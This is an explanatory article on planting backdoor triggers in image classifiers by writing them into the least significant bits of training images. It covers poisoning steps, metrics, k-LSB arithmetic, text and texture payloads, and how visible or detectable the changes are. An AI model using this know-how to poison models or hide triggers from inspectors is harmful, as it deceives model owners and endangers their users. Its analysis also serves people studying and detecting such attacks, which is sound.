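# Hiding backdoor triggers in the least significant bits of images: how k-LSB embedding works and how it is detected

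## What is a backdoor trigger, and why hide it in an image's lowest bits?

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes a trained image classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker. The classifier works normally on images without the pattern, so its owner has little reason to distrust it. The attacker usually plants the backdoor by tampering with some of the classifier's training images. The first triggers were easy to see, such as a few bright pixels in a corner or a yellow square on a road sign. Researchers have since hidden triggers in an image's least significant bits, the last binary digits of the numbers that encode its colours, where changes are too small for people to notice. This technique comes from steganography, the practice of hiding data inside ordinary-looking files. Such data can be detected with steganalysis, a long-established set of methods for testing whether a file contains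 hidden data without knowing what was hidden.

### Pixels, bits and bit planes

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The usual format stores each number in eight bits (binary digits), so it ranges from 0, none of that colour, to 255, the maximum. From left to right, the bits are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The value 138 is written 10001010 because 128 + 8 + 2 = 138. Flipping the first bit changes 138 to 10, a large drop in brightness, but flipping the last bit, called the least significant bit (LSB), only changes it to 139.

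Taking the same bit from every value in one colour channel gives a black-and-white picture called a bit plane. Each channel has eight bit planes, so a colour image has 24. The top plane of a photograph usually shows a rough outline of the scene, while the bottom one tends to look like television static. Even a small image can hold a fair amount of data in its lowest bits. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of thumbnails in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values and the same number of LSBs.

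### How the attack works

An image classifier uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for each class from an image's pixel values. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. To train the classifier, a developer runs labelled images through it, uses a loss function to measure how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. This procedure does not check whether the labels are correct, and the classifier can learn to use any feature of the pixels that helps predict them.

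The attack exploits this in four steps.

1. The attacker picks a trigger and a target label, say "truck".
2. The attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training images and changes their labels to "truck". These are the poisoned images.
3. The victim trains the classifier in the ordinary way.
4. At test time the attacker presents a new image with the trigger on it, and the classifier answers "truck".

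Step 3 works because the poisoned labels contradict the clean ones. A poisoned photograph of a cat is labeled "truck", while thousands of clean photographs of cats are labeled "cat", so the trigger helps to predict the false label and nothing about the animal does. Training can lower the loss on clean and poisoned images together by finding weights that classify cats as cats unless the trigger is present.

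Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated a backdoor in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The customer normally fixes the network's design, so an attacker can't add a second network to detect the trigger and override the first. They therefore tested whether one standard network could both classify digits and respond to the trigger through its weights alone. Their simplest trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the genuine images. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over that of an honestly trained network, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits were not given the false label.

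They then turned to photographs of American road signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honest network. One might suspect that the square does its damage just by covering part of the sign, and a variant of the experiment with randomly chosen false labels speaks to that. There the square cut the honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, so covering the sign does cost something, but the backdoored network fell to 1.3%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

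### Who could do this

The weaker kind of attacker only supplies data, a position Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) call partial control in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. This attacker can slip poisoned images into a data set, for instance by leaving them on the internet for others to collect, and can sometimes set the labels, but someone else runs the training. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied such a case in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, in which a developer trains a model on a large public data set of uncertain origin and then refines it on a small private one. The developer can still inspect every training image.

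A hired training service has full control over the data, labels, loss function and training settings. The customer receives a finished model and never sees the training set that the service really used. The customer can hold back some clean images and reject any model that scores too low on them, but a backdoored model passes this check easily. The publisher of a ready-made model is in much the same position as the training service, and so is anyone who can swap the file on its way to the user. The 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, the work on digits and road signs by Gu, Liu and colleagues, reported security weaknesses in two popular model repositories that would allow such a swap.

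A backdoor attack requires someone to poison the model's training and later give the finished model an image containing the trigger. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) says backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. A trigger in the lowest bits must be submitted in a digital file, because it can't be placed on a physical object such as a stop sign.

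### Three numbers that describe an attack

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's label. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger. Poisoning rate is the share of training images that are poisoned, but its definition varies enough between papers to mislead readers.

In an example with invented numbers, a training set has 50,000 images in ten equal classes. The attacker copies 500 images from the nine classes other than "truck", adds the trigger to the copies, labels them "truck", and swaps them for 500 genuine truck images so that the class sizes stay the same.

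| Way of counting | Calculation | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Over the whole set | 500 / 50,000 | 1% |
| Over the "truck" class | 500 / 5,000 | 10% |
| Poisoned images against clean ones | 500 / 49,500 | 1.01% |

Guo and colleagues define the poisoning rate both as a share of the whole set and as a share of one class. Truong and colleagues poisoned 10% of one class in their main setting, which was about 2% of the whole set in their five-class collection of flower photographs. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) calculates the rate by dividing the number of poisoned images by the number of clean ones. This makes little difference at 1%, but it gives a half-poisoned set a rate of 100%. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies of digit images without removing any originals, so copying 10% of the images made the final set about 9.1% poisoned (0.1 / 1.1).

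Suppose the test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them trucks. The model classifies 9,400 correctly when no trigger is present, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The attacker adds the trigger to the 9,000 images that are not trucks, and the model classifies 8,730 of them as trucks. The attack success rate is 8,730 / 9,000, or 97%. Guo and colleagues leave the target class, here trucks, out of this count. If the trucks were included, a flawless model with no backdoor would score 10%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate over the whole test distribution, so low success rates from different papers are not always comparable.

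Clean accuracy is informative only when compared with that of a model trained the same way without a backdoor, and the two can be equal. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a BadNets patch on 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training images gave an attack success rate of 100%, while clean accuracy was 94.7%, the same as for the model without a backdoor. If the rate covers all 50,000 training images, 0.3% is 150 images.

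### Why an attacker turns to steganography

A yellow square works on the network, but anyone who looks at the picture can see it. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) describe a company that buys a face-recognition system for its doors from a malicious provider. If an administrator checks the submitted images and sees the same odd mark on several, the company may audit the model or drop the provider. To avoid this, Li, Xue and colleagues adapted the BadNets attack by writing the trigger into the lowest bits. In steganography, the untouched picture is called the cover image and the bits written into it are the payload. k-LSB embedding replaces the k lowest bits of each chosen value with payload. Their example changes a value of 138 to 139, although the binary digits they print for 138 are those of 134.

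An invisible trigger does not hide the false labels, so a developer who looks through the training set will still find a cat labelled "truck". Guo and colleagues expect false-label attacks to fail against a developer who inspects the data, unless the poisoned share is so small that the wrong labels go unnoticed. Hiding the trigger still helps a little during inspection, because a wrong label could pass for a clerical error if it didn't always appear with a visible mark such as a yellow square. It helps more at test time, when a guard or an administrator sees only the submitted picture, without a label. A hired training service benefits most, because its customer never sees the training images.

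### A message must be read back, a trigger only learned

In ordinary steganography, the payload is a message that the recipient must recover exactly. Some backdoors also require exact recovery. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes one that hides a digital signature in an image's LSBs and activates only if the signature is valid, so a single wrong pixel prevents activation. The 512-bit signature fits in the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, but a signature of about 19,000 bits from another scheme does not.

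The payload of a learned trigger can be a sentence, a logo or plain noise, because nobody needs to decode it. Training only requires a consistent pattern that distinguishes triggered images from clean ones, and the attacker can strengthen that pattern by writing the same bits into every triggered image. Capacity and exact recovery therefore matter much less than they do in ordinary steganography.

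Whether a classifier can learn the trigger matters much more. A program that knows where to look can read a message in the LSBs however faint it is, but a classifier has to learn the trigger during training, from the same pixel values that carry the picture. Li and colleagues point out that visible triggers are easy to learn because they contrast sharply with the surrounding pixels, and that an invisible trigger loses this contrast and may be harder to activate. They had reason to think a classifier could still learn it as a feature, because neural networks already detect this kind of steganography well. By the same argument, a defender could train another network to detect the altered bits.

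### Unseen by whom?

Papers on backdoors use "stealth" to mean several things. Some use it to mean unchanged clean accuracy, which is better called by that name. Three other senses matter for a trigger in the lowest bits.

A trigger can be hidden from people, from statistical tests on the image, or from an analyst who studies the trained model's weights or internal signals. A trigger that people can't see, perhaps even with the original picture alongside, may still be detectable by software. Li and colleagues acknowledge that LSB replacement disturbs the natural distribution of bits and leaves traces that software can find. The original BadNets triggers were visible to people and also left signs inside the model. Gu and colleagues found filters in the digit network that had specialised in the trigger, and three groups of neurons in the road-sign network that were active only when the trigger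 was present.

How well a trigger is hidden in an image is poor evidence of how well the backdoor is hidden in the model. Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks both by how much they change the image and by the traces they leave in the model. Across 76 combinations of attack, data set and poisoning rate, the two kinds of measure ranked the attacks almost independently. Changes to the image had an average rank correlation of −0.09 with the separation of triggered from clean images inside the network, and −0.28 with traces in the weights and channels, where +1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. These correlations are too weak to establish that a fainter trigger makes the model more conspicuous.

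One attack in the study, BppAttack, is fairly similar to an LSB trigger. It rounds colour values to slightly coarser steps, and it changed the images the least of the ten attacks. But with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, its triggered images separated from the clean ones inside the network about as sharply as those with a BadNets patch (silhouette scores of 0.500 and 0.507, where higher means more distinct clusters). Tajalli and colleagues did not test an LSB trigger, and all their image measures compare a triggered image with its original, which an examiner with a suspect file does not have. What the examiner can find depends on exactly how the attacker wrote the bits.

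## How does k-LSB embedding work?

In k-LSB embedding, replacing the k lowest bits of a value with payload takes one line of arithmetic:

new value = old value − (old value mod 2^k) + m

"Mod" means the remainder after division, and the remainder after dividing by 2^k is the value of the k lowest bits. Subtracting it sets those bits to zero. The number m, from 0 to 2^k − 1, is the value of the next k bits of the payload, and adding it writes them into the zeroed positions.

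The value 138 is 10001010 in binary. At k = 1, dividing 138 by 2 leaves no remainder, so nothing is subtracted. A payload bit of 1 changes 138 to 139, and a payload bit of 0 leaves it unchanged. At k = 4, dividing 138 by 16 leaves a remainder of 10, which is the value of the low four bits, 1010. Subtracting 10 gives 128, or 10000000. If the next four payload bits are 0101, or 5, adding 5 gives 133, or 10000101.

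Anyone who knows k can read the payload by taking the pixel value modulo 2^k. For example, when k = 4, a pixel value of 133 gives a payload of 133 mod 16 = 5. The original low bits cannot be recovered, because all sixteen values from 128 to 143 become 133 when the payload is 5.

The largest possible change is 2^k − 1, which occurs when the old low bits are all zeros and the payload is all ones, or the reverse. Most changes are smaller, and a value whose low bits already match the payload does not change. At k = 4, for example, 138 can fall by at most 10 (to 128) or rise by at most 5 (to 143). Since the high bits stay fixed, a value always stays within the same block of 2^k consecutive values, so it can't drop below 0 or exceed 255.

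Notation for this step varies. *Random embedded calibrated statistical blind steganalysis using cross validated support vector machine* writes the one-bit case as 2[x/2] + m, which means halving the value x, dropping any fraction, doubling the result and adding the payload bit m. The file must store the new values exactly, so *An Image Steganography Scheme using Randomized Algorithm and Context-Free Grammar* (2012) describes the technique as one for uncompressed formats such as BMP and TIFF.

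### How much an image can hold

An image's capacity is width × height × channels × k bits. The table applies this formula to the two image sizes that matter most below, assuming every value carries payload and each character of text takes eight bits.

| k | Largest change | 32×32 colour image | 28×28 grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3,072 bits (384 characters) | 784 bits (98 characters) |
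| 2 | 3 | 6,144 bits (768 characters) | 1,568 bits (196 characters) |
| 3 | 7 | 9,216 bits (1,152 characters) | 2,352 bits (294 characters) |
| 4 | 15 | 12,288 bits (1,536 characters) | 3,136 bits (392 characters) |

Capacity grows in proportion to k, while the largest possible change to a colour value roughly doubles with each extra bit. Li and colleagues give a maximum of 1,536 characters for a 32×32 colour image when k is four.

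### Text as the payload

Li and colleagues use text as their trigger. They convert each character to its ASCII code, a standard numbering of letters and symbols, and write that number as eight bits. A capital A has the code 65, which is 01000001. Chadha, Satam and colleagues (2013), in *Image Steganography using Karhunen-Loève Transform and Least Bit Substitution*, hide the same letter in eight grey pixels at k = 1. In decimal, their example looks like this:

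| Payload bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old value | 151 | 140 | 210 | 74 | 38 | 67 | 21 | 87 |
| New value | 150 | 141 | 210 | 74 | 38 | 66 | 20 | 87 |

Four of the eight values change. That is typical, because a payload bit has about an even chance of matching the bit it replaces.

Li and colleagues fill one bit plane at a time. They write the text across the whole image in the lowest plane, then return to the beginning and continue any leftover text in the next plane up. Their standard trigger is the word "Apple" repeated 100 times, which makes 500 characters or 4,000 bits. On a 32×32 colour image, the text fills the lowest plane, and the remaining 928 bits take up about 30% of the next one. The lowest plane holds 384 characters, so the next plane begins with the "e" of the 77th "Apple".

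Of the values, 928 receive two payload bits (k = 2) and the other 2,144 receive one (k = 1). For example, the second value in the image gets a 1 from the "A" that starts the lowest plane and a 1 from the "e" that starts the next, so m is 3. The positions of the 928 values depend on the writing order. If the program writes red, green and blue for each pixel in turn, they end two-thirds of the way along the tenth row. If it finishes one colour channel before starting the next, they cover about nine-tenths of the first channel.

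The embedded text is always the same, so it produces the same pattern of least significant bits in every triggered image. Its first two bits are 0 and 1, so the first pixel value is even and the second is odd in every triggered image, but not consistently in clean images.

The formula implies that the text also leaves a very faint pattern of brightness. If a value carries one payload bit, and clean images have odd and even values there equally often, a bit of 1 raises the value by half a step on average, because even values go up by 1 and odd ones stay the same. A bit of 0 lowers it by half a step on average. At k = 4, if all 16 values of the low four bits are equally common in clean images, the average shift ranges from −7.5 to +7.5, depending on the payload. Raising k therefore gives a network a stronger signal as well as more bits.

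Li and colleagues also varied the length of the text. A 200-character text covers about half of the lowest bit plane of a 32×32 colour image, and a 600-character text fills that plane and 56% of the next. The network learned longer texts more easily, but none of these lengths needs more than two planes.

The 500-character trigger is harder to explain on MNIST, a data set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. At four bits per pixel, such an image holds only 3,136 bits, but the text needs 4,000. Li and colleagues list the same text for MNIST as for their colour images and do not explain how they made it fit. If their procedure ran without a limit, the text would fill five bit planes and put 80 bits in a sixth. The black background, where the values are 0, would turn into grey speckle with values up to 31 and a few higher. That is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect similarity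 to the originals that they report for MNIST. Perhaps they enlarged the images to 32 by 32, which would provide just enough room at k = 4, with 4,096 bits, or perhaps the program cut the text short. It is therefore unclear how many bits per value the MNIST results represent.

### A picture as the payload

The payload can also be another picture. The usual approach takes the top k bits of each hidden value, which hold most of its brightness, and writes them into the k lowest bits of the cover value. Suppose k = 4, the cover value is 138, and the corresponding hidden value is 203, or 11001011 in binary. The top four bits of 203 are 1100, or 12. Clearing the four lowest bits of 138 leaves 128, so the new value is 128 + 12 = 140. The recipient computes 140 mod 16 to get 12, then multiplies by 16 to get 192, a fair approximation of 203. The recovered picture has 16 shades per channel instead of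 256.

Chadha and colleagues describe an alternative that preserves all of the hidden image's data. It splits each hidden value into k-bit units and stores them across several cover values. At k = 4, each hidden value takes up two cover values, so the cover must be at least twice the size of the hidden image.

Elharrouss, Almaadeed and Al-Maadeed (2020), in *An image steganography approach based on k-least significant bits (k-LSB)*, use the name k-LSB for a scheme that hides one image inside another. Chadha and colleagues had already described the basic step of replacing the "rightmost k-bits" of each pixel. Elharrouss and colleagues focus on two practical problems. A recipient needs to know which part of the image to decode, so their method includes a step that detects the blocks containing the hidden image. Embedding can also degrade the image that carries it, so they apply a quality enhancement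 method to compensate. Their keywords include an entropy filter, which measures how disordered the values around each pixel are and may well be what locates the blocks.

Luo, Li and Peng (2025), in *LBP-LSB Co-Optimisation for Dynamic Unseen Backdoor Attacks*, use only the embedding half of such a scheme, which is all a backdoor needs. For CIFAR-10, they shrink a trigger picture to 16×16 pixels in greyscale and convert it to a texture map called a local binary pattern. To make the map, a program compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, writes a 1 for each neighbour at least as bright and a 0 for each darker one, and reads the eight bits as a number from 0 to 255. The top four bits of that number then replace the lowest four bits of each of the cover pixel's red, green and blue values.

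Luo and colleagues keep the top four bits of the texture code because, they say, these carry the main structure of the picture. That reasoning is wrong here, because each bit in a texture code records a comparison with one neighbour and its position only shows which neighbour. The four discarded bits are no less informative than the four kept. The reasoning does hold for an ordinary brightness value, where the top bit is worth 128 and the bottom one 1. The mistake doesn't stop the attack from working, because the trigger still has a consistent pattern.

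Treating the three channels separately can still distort colour, although they also say it prevents this. Each channel receives the same payload, but how much it changes depends on the bits being replaced. With a payload of 6, a pixel with red 138, green 133 and blue 143 becomes 134 in all three channels. Red drops by 4, blue drops by 9 and green rises by 1, so the slightly tinted pixel becomes pure grey.

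The texture trigger, a 16×16 block at k = 4, takes 16 × 16 × 3 × 4 = 3,072 bits by the capacity formula, somewhat fewer than the 4,000 bits of the "Apple" text. The block covers a quarter of the image and can change a value by up to 15, while the text is spread over every value and changes none by more than 3. In the lowest plane, the embedding rate is 25% for the block and 100% for the text. Over the four lowest planes, the block's rate is still 25% but the text's drops to about 33%, so an embedding rate means little without knowing which planes it covers.

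The text trigger always starts at the beginning of the image, while the position of the block trigger varies from one image to the next. The block's contents stay the same, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation because a defender can look for the repeated content.

### Why stop at four bits?

Li and colleagues limit their embedding to four bits. Changing four bits can shift a value by at most 15, and they argue that a larger shift makes the difference from the cover "dramatic". A fifth bit would allow shifts of up to 31. These are worst-case figures, and Li and colleagues support the limit with no experiment comparing four bits with five.

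Other sources set different limits on how many bits can carry data. *An Image Steganography Scheme using Randomized Algorithm and Context-Free Grammar* warns of visible artefacts above three bits per colour. Wu, Yang and Li (2018), in *StegNet*, say that LSB methods can use up to half of an image's bits for the payload, which is four bits per value or 12 per colour pixel, but their four-bit example shows a vague outline of the hidden picture. Chadha and colleagues measured an error in the cover of 0.40 at one bit, 0.64 at two and 1.77 at four, and judged the four-bit image the poorest of the three. They used a different pair of pictures for each setting, so some of that increase may come from the pictures.

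Part of the disagreement probably comes from what people hide. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so their top bits form coherent shapes. Those shapes persist when the bits become the lowest bits of another image, and the eye is good at picking out outlines. Hidden text has no such shapes and looks like fine, regular grain. The cover image matters too, since a change of 15 stands out more in a clear sky than in gravel. The four-bit limit is therefore a rule of thumb. Luo and colleagues use all four bits, but the limit hardly constrains the "Apple" trigger, which uses two planes on a 32×32 colour image.

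### Replacement and matching

The method described so far is LSB replacement. At k = 1, it can only leave an even value unchanged or raise it by 1, and it can only leave an odd value unchanged or lower it by 1. For example, 138 and 139 can each become the other, but 138 can never become 137. There is no reason to expect natural noise in a photograph to follow this rule. *Steganalysis* (2014) notes that tests for hidden data exploit this asymmetry.

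LSB matching removes the asymmetry of LSB replacement, which can only raise even values and lower odd ones. As in replacement, a value stays the same if its last bit already equals the payload bit. Otherwise, the program adds or subtracts 1 at random. To store a 1 in the value 138, it may choose either 137 or 139, since both are odd. If a value of 0 or 255 has to change, the program must add 1 to the 0 or subtract 1 from the 255 to stay within the valid range. According to *LSB Matching Steganalysis Based on Patterns of Pixel Differences and Random Embedding* (2017), this method, also called ±1 embedding, goes back to Sharp in 2001. *A novel magic LSB substitution method (M-LSB-SM) using multi-level encryption* (2015) points out that the recipient reads the message the same way for both methods, by collecting the last bits.

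At k = 1, LSB replacement and LSB matching both change a value by at most 1, but matching can alter more than the lowest bit plane. For example, adding 1 to 127 (01111111) gives 128 (10000000), which flips all eight bits. The pixel looks practically the same because its brightness changes by only one step, but comparing the bit planes with the original's would reveal differences in the upper planes, which replacement at k = 1 never changes.

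Matching also has a drawback for backdoors that does not arise when a program reads the message. Replacement moves values in a direction set by the payload, which leaves a faint pattern averaging half a step up or down. Matching moves values up and down equally often, so these shifts cancel out on average, except for values at the very ends of the scale. A network would then have to learn from the arrangement of odd and even values alone, which is likely to be harder than learning from a slight difference in brightness. Li and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both use replacement.

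## How many bits can change before the image looks different?

Changing only the lowest bit of each value is probably too faint to see in ordinary viewing. Changing the lowest four bits should show on a smooth part of a picture but can go unnoticed on a textured one. There is little direct evidence, because Li and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both measure how invisible their triggers are with similarity scores rather than by asking people.

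### How far the pixel values move

The simplest score compares two images value by value. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts it on a decibel scale:

PSNR = 10 × log10(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a closer match. For k-LSB embedding, a short calculation gives the MSE to expect. Call the value of the old low bits r and the value of the payload bits m, so that the change is m − r. Assume that r and m are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2^k − 1, and that neither depends on the other. Each then has a variance of (4^k − 1)/12. The average change is zero, so the mean squared change is the sum of the two variances:

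expected MSE = (4^k − 1) / 6

When k = 1, the payload bit matches the bit it replaces half the time, and nothing changes. The other half of the time, the value moves by 1, so the average squared change is 0.5. The figures in the table are calculated, not measured, and assume that every value in the image carries payload.

| k | Expected MSE | Typical change (root of the MSE) | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
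| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 51.1 dB |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 44.2 dB |
| 3 | 10.5 | 3.2 | 37.9 dB |
| 4 | 42.5 | 6.5 | 31.9 dB |
| 5 | 170.5 | 13.1 | 25.8 dB |

The second bit lowers the PSNR by 7 dB and each later one by a little over 6, because the squared error roughly quadruples each time. Luo and colleagues treat anything above 40 dB as virtually imperceptible, 30 to 40 dB as minor distortion and 20 to 30 dB as noticeable. On that scale the fifth bit is the first to cause noticeable distortion, which agrees with the four-bit limit that Li and colleagues set. This agreement only weakly supports the limit, since Luo and colleagues cite no viewing test for their bands.

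If only part of the image carries payload, the MSE shrinks in proportion. Luo and colleagues write four bits into a quarter of each CIFAR-10 image. The formula gives a PSNR of 37.9 dB for this, and they report 36.23 dB. They also attack Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, with a block that covers 19% of the image. The formula gives 39.0 dB for that block, and they report 37.89 dB.

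Both measured scores are more than 1 dB too low, probably because the payload isn't random. It consists of the top four bits of texture codes, in which a 1 marks a neighbour at least as bright as the central pixel. A flat patch of the trigger picture therefore gives all ones, a payload of 15. Writing 15 over random low bits gives an expected MSE of 77.5, compared with 42.5 for a random payload. The reported CIFAR-10 score implies an MSE of about 62 inside the block, which a trigger picture with plenty of flat area could produce.

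Li and colleagues' "Apple" text shows the same effect on a smaller scale. With random bits in the same positions, a CIFAR-10 image would score 47.7 dB. In three-quarters of the values that take two bits, the text's two bits are equal (00 or 11), so the payload is 0 or 3 more often than it would be with random bits. This lowers the expected score to 47.1 dB, assuming the cover image's low bits are random.

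The formula can also show that a published score can't be right. *A Novel Magic LSB Substitution Method (M-LSB-SM) using Multi-Level Encryption* (Muhammad, Sajjad and colleagues, 2015) hides 8 KB of text in colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, which is one bit per pixel, or one colour value in three. The formula gives 55.9 dB, and the paper reports 55.83 dB for plain LSB replacement in a picture of peppers. But its average over 150 images is only 45.28 dB, lower than the 48.1 dB that would result from changing every colour value by 1. The paper uses the brightest value in the images as the peak instead of 255, which lowers the score of dark pictures, but a typical image would need a brightest value of about 75 to explain the average. Something else, perhaps resizing or a lossy file format, probably altered many of the images.

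### Scores meant to resemble human vision

PSNR depends only on the size of the errors, not on where they fall or what surrounds them. In *Stego image quality and the reliability of PSNR*, Almohammad and Ghinea (2010) asked people to rate images carrying hidden data and found that PSNR correlated poorly with the ratings. They tested four methods of hiding data in JPEG files, using five greyscale images, so their results do not cover LSB replacement.

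The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small blocks of the two images by brightness, contrast and structure. For a block x in one image and the matching block y in the other, the usual formula is:

SSIM = (2·μx·μy + C1)(2·σxy + C2) / ((μx² + μy² + C1)(σx² + σy² + C2))

Here μ is a block's mean, σ² its variance and σxy the covariance of the two blocks. C1 and C2 are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all blocks, and identical images score 1.

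The perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) is SSIM computed after aligning the two images, so that a slight shift or tilt doesn't lower the score. An LSB trigger doesn't shift or tilt the image, so PASS and SSIM should be practically the same.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by passing both through a neural network trained to classify photographs. It scales the network's internal signals at several layers by learned weights, averages the squared differences between the images over all positions, and adds up the results across layers. Identical images score 0. A low score means that the change barely affects this network's internal signals, but a person might still notice it and another network might still respond to it.

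Li and colleagues compared their text trigger with the two BadNets triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of pixels. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German road-sign photographs.

| Data set | Score | Single pixel | Pattern | "Apple" text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PASS | 0.9890 | 0.9610 | 0.9994 |
| MNIST | LPIPS | 0.0068 | 0.0247 | 0.00003 |
| CIFAR-10 | PASS | 0.9916 | 0.9714 | 0.9997 |
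| CIFAR-10 | LPIPS | 0.0079 | 0.0238 | 0.00014 |
| GTSRB | PASS | 0.9909 | 0.9695 | 0.9997 |
| GTSRB | LPIPS | 0.0063 | 0.0214 | 0.00012 |

The text is closest to the original on every line, but the visible triggers also score very well. Luo and colleagues call an SSIM between 0.95 and 1 virtually imperceptible, and every BadNets score in the table falls in that range, including those for a pattern that anyone can see. A score of 0.97 or 0.99 is therefore weak evidence by itself that people won't notice a trigger.

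Their other bands are no more reliable. ReFool, an attack that adds a fake reflection to a photograph, had a PSNR of 15.35 dB on CIFAR-10, which they class as severe distortion. Its SSIM of 0.779 falls in their band for noticeable distortion, but its LPIPS of 0.0514 falls in the range where they say people could hardly tell the images apart. Their own trigger has better PSNR and SSIM on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but worse LPIPS (0.0037 against 0.0010).

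The SSIM of 0.9994 reported for the text on MNIST doesn't fit text written across a black background, even in one bit plane. SSIM is very sensitive to changes in pure black, where even a tiny mean is large compared with zero. If the "Apple" text fills only the lowest bit plane of a black block, the block's mean rises to 0.4 and its variance to 0.24, because 16 of every 40 bits in the text are ones. With the constants that Li and colleagues give, the block scores about 0.97, although no pixel is brighter than 1 out of 255. If just one block in sixteen is pure black, that limits the image's average to about 0.998. Four random bits per value would lower a black block's score to about 0.08.

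### What an average hides

Turning one pixel white in a black greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels gives a PSNR of 60 dB. That is well above the 51.1 dB of one-bit noise across the whole image, yet the white dot is easier to see. All the scores above average over the image in some way, so a large undamaged area can make up for a small damaged one.

In *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, Winkler and Süsstrunk showed 13 observers pairs of greyscale pictures, one with added noise and one without, and lowered the noise until the observers could no longer tell which one had it. Noise was easiest to see on plain grey, and any picture content made it harder to see. The observers said they concentrated on the spots where noise was most visible. They needed more total noise energy to detect noise that was spread more widely, so the extra noise elsewhere had not helped them.

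The overall energy of an image did not help predict these thresholds. The standard deviation of the pixel values in the smoothest small square of the central area was a much better predictor. On logarithmic scales, it had a 95% correlation with the threshold for white noise. Squares of about 9 by 9 pixels or larger worked best, but a CIFAR-10 image has room for only nine 9 by 9 squares without overlap. A photo of an aeroplane against the sky will usually contain a smooth one, but a photo of a frog on gravel may not.

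Smooth areas can also show banding. Suppose k = 4 and the payload is 5 at every pixel in part of a sky. Values from 128 to 143 all become 133, and values from 144 to 159 all become 149, so a gentle gradient turns into flat strips with a jump of 16 between them. A hidden picture with a flat background, or a texture code from a flat patch, can cause this, while text produces grain instead. *Content Aware Quantization* (2014) identifies smooth gradients without noise or texture as the most demanding material when engineers decide how many bits an image format needs.

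The distortion formula doesn't hold for the black background of MNIST, where the low bits are all zeros and every change makes a pixel brighter. With four random payload bits, background pixels brighten by 7.5 on average and their MSE is 77.5, which gives a PSNR of 29.2 dB instead of the formula's 31.9 dB. The changes appear as scattered dark grey specks. The brightest, at 15 out of 255, emit about 0.5% of the light of a white pixel on a standard screen, so a viewer might notice them only in a dark room.

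Enlarging an image makes fine grain easier to see, and people who inspect 32-by-32 thumbnails will nearly always enlarge them. *Determining Visibility Thresholds for Spatial and Spatiotemporal Chromatic Noise* (2019) reports that sensitivity to colour noise declines quickly as the noise gets finer. Winkler and Süsstrunk found that people detected noise of 5 to 10 cycles per degree of the visual field more easily than noise of 10 to 20. Their screen showed 30 pixels per degree, so the finest possible pattern, alternating from one pixel to the next, had 15 cycles per degree. Doubling the size of each pixel halves that to 7.5, in the middle of the range people detected more easily.

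Stretching the contrast has a more direct effect. If a viewer brightens a dark area so that values from 0 to 31 fill the whole range up to 255, flipping the lowest bit changes the displayed value by about 8 instead of 1.

### Where noise becomes visible

Xiao, Farrell and Wandell (2005), in *Psychophysical thresholds and digital camera sensitivity*, measured how much noise people can detect on a plain background. Three observers in a darkened room looked at two grey discs, one with random noise, and pressed a button to say which was noisy. The threshold, the noise level at which observers were right 82% of the time, was 3–5% of the background's luminance (the light it emits) from very dim to very bright backgrounds. Noise below 3% was barely visible to any of the three.

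Pixel values are not proportional to luminance, so k-LSB noise must be converted to luminance changes before it can be compared with this threshold. On an sRGB screen, one step in pixel value at mid-grey (128) changes the luminance by about 1.7%. The calculated figures below combine that percentage with the typical changes in the first table. Noise that differs between red, green and blue partly cancels out in luminance, so it is fainter than noise that is the same in all three.

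| k | Same noise in all three colours | Independent noise in each colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 11.0% | 8.3% |

By this estimate, one-bit noise at mid-grey is well below the threshold, two-bit noise is just under it, three-bit noise reaches it, and four-bit noise is clearly above it. The "Apple" text should be invisible in a CIFAR-10 image, where it uses one bit in most values and two in the rest. The four-bit block used by Luo and colleagues should be visible if it lands on a smooth area.

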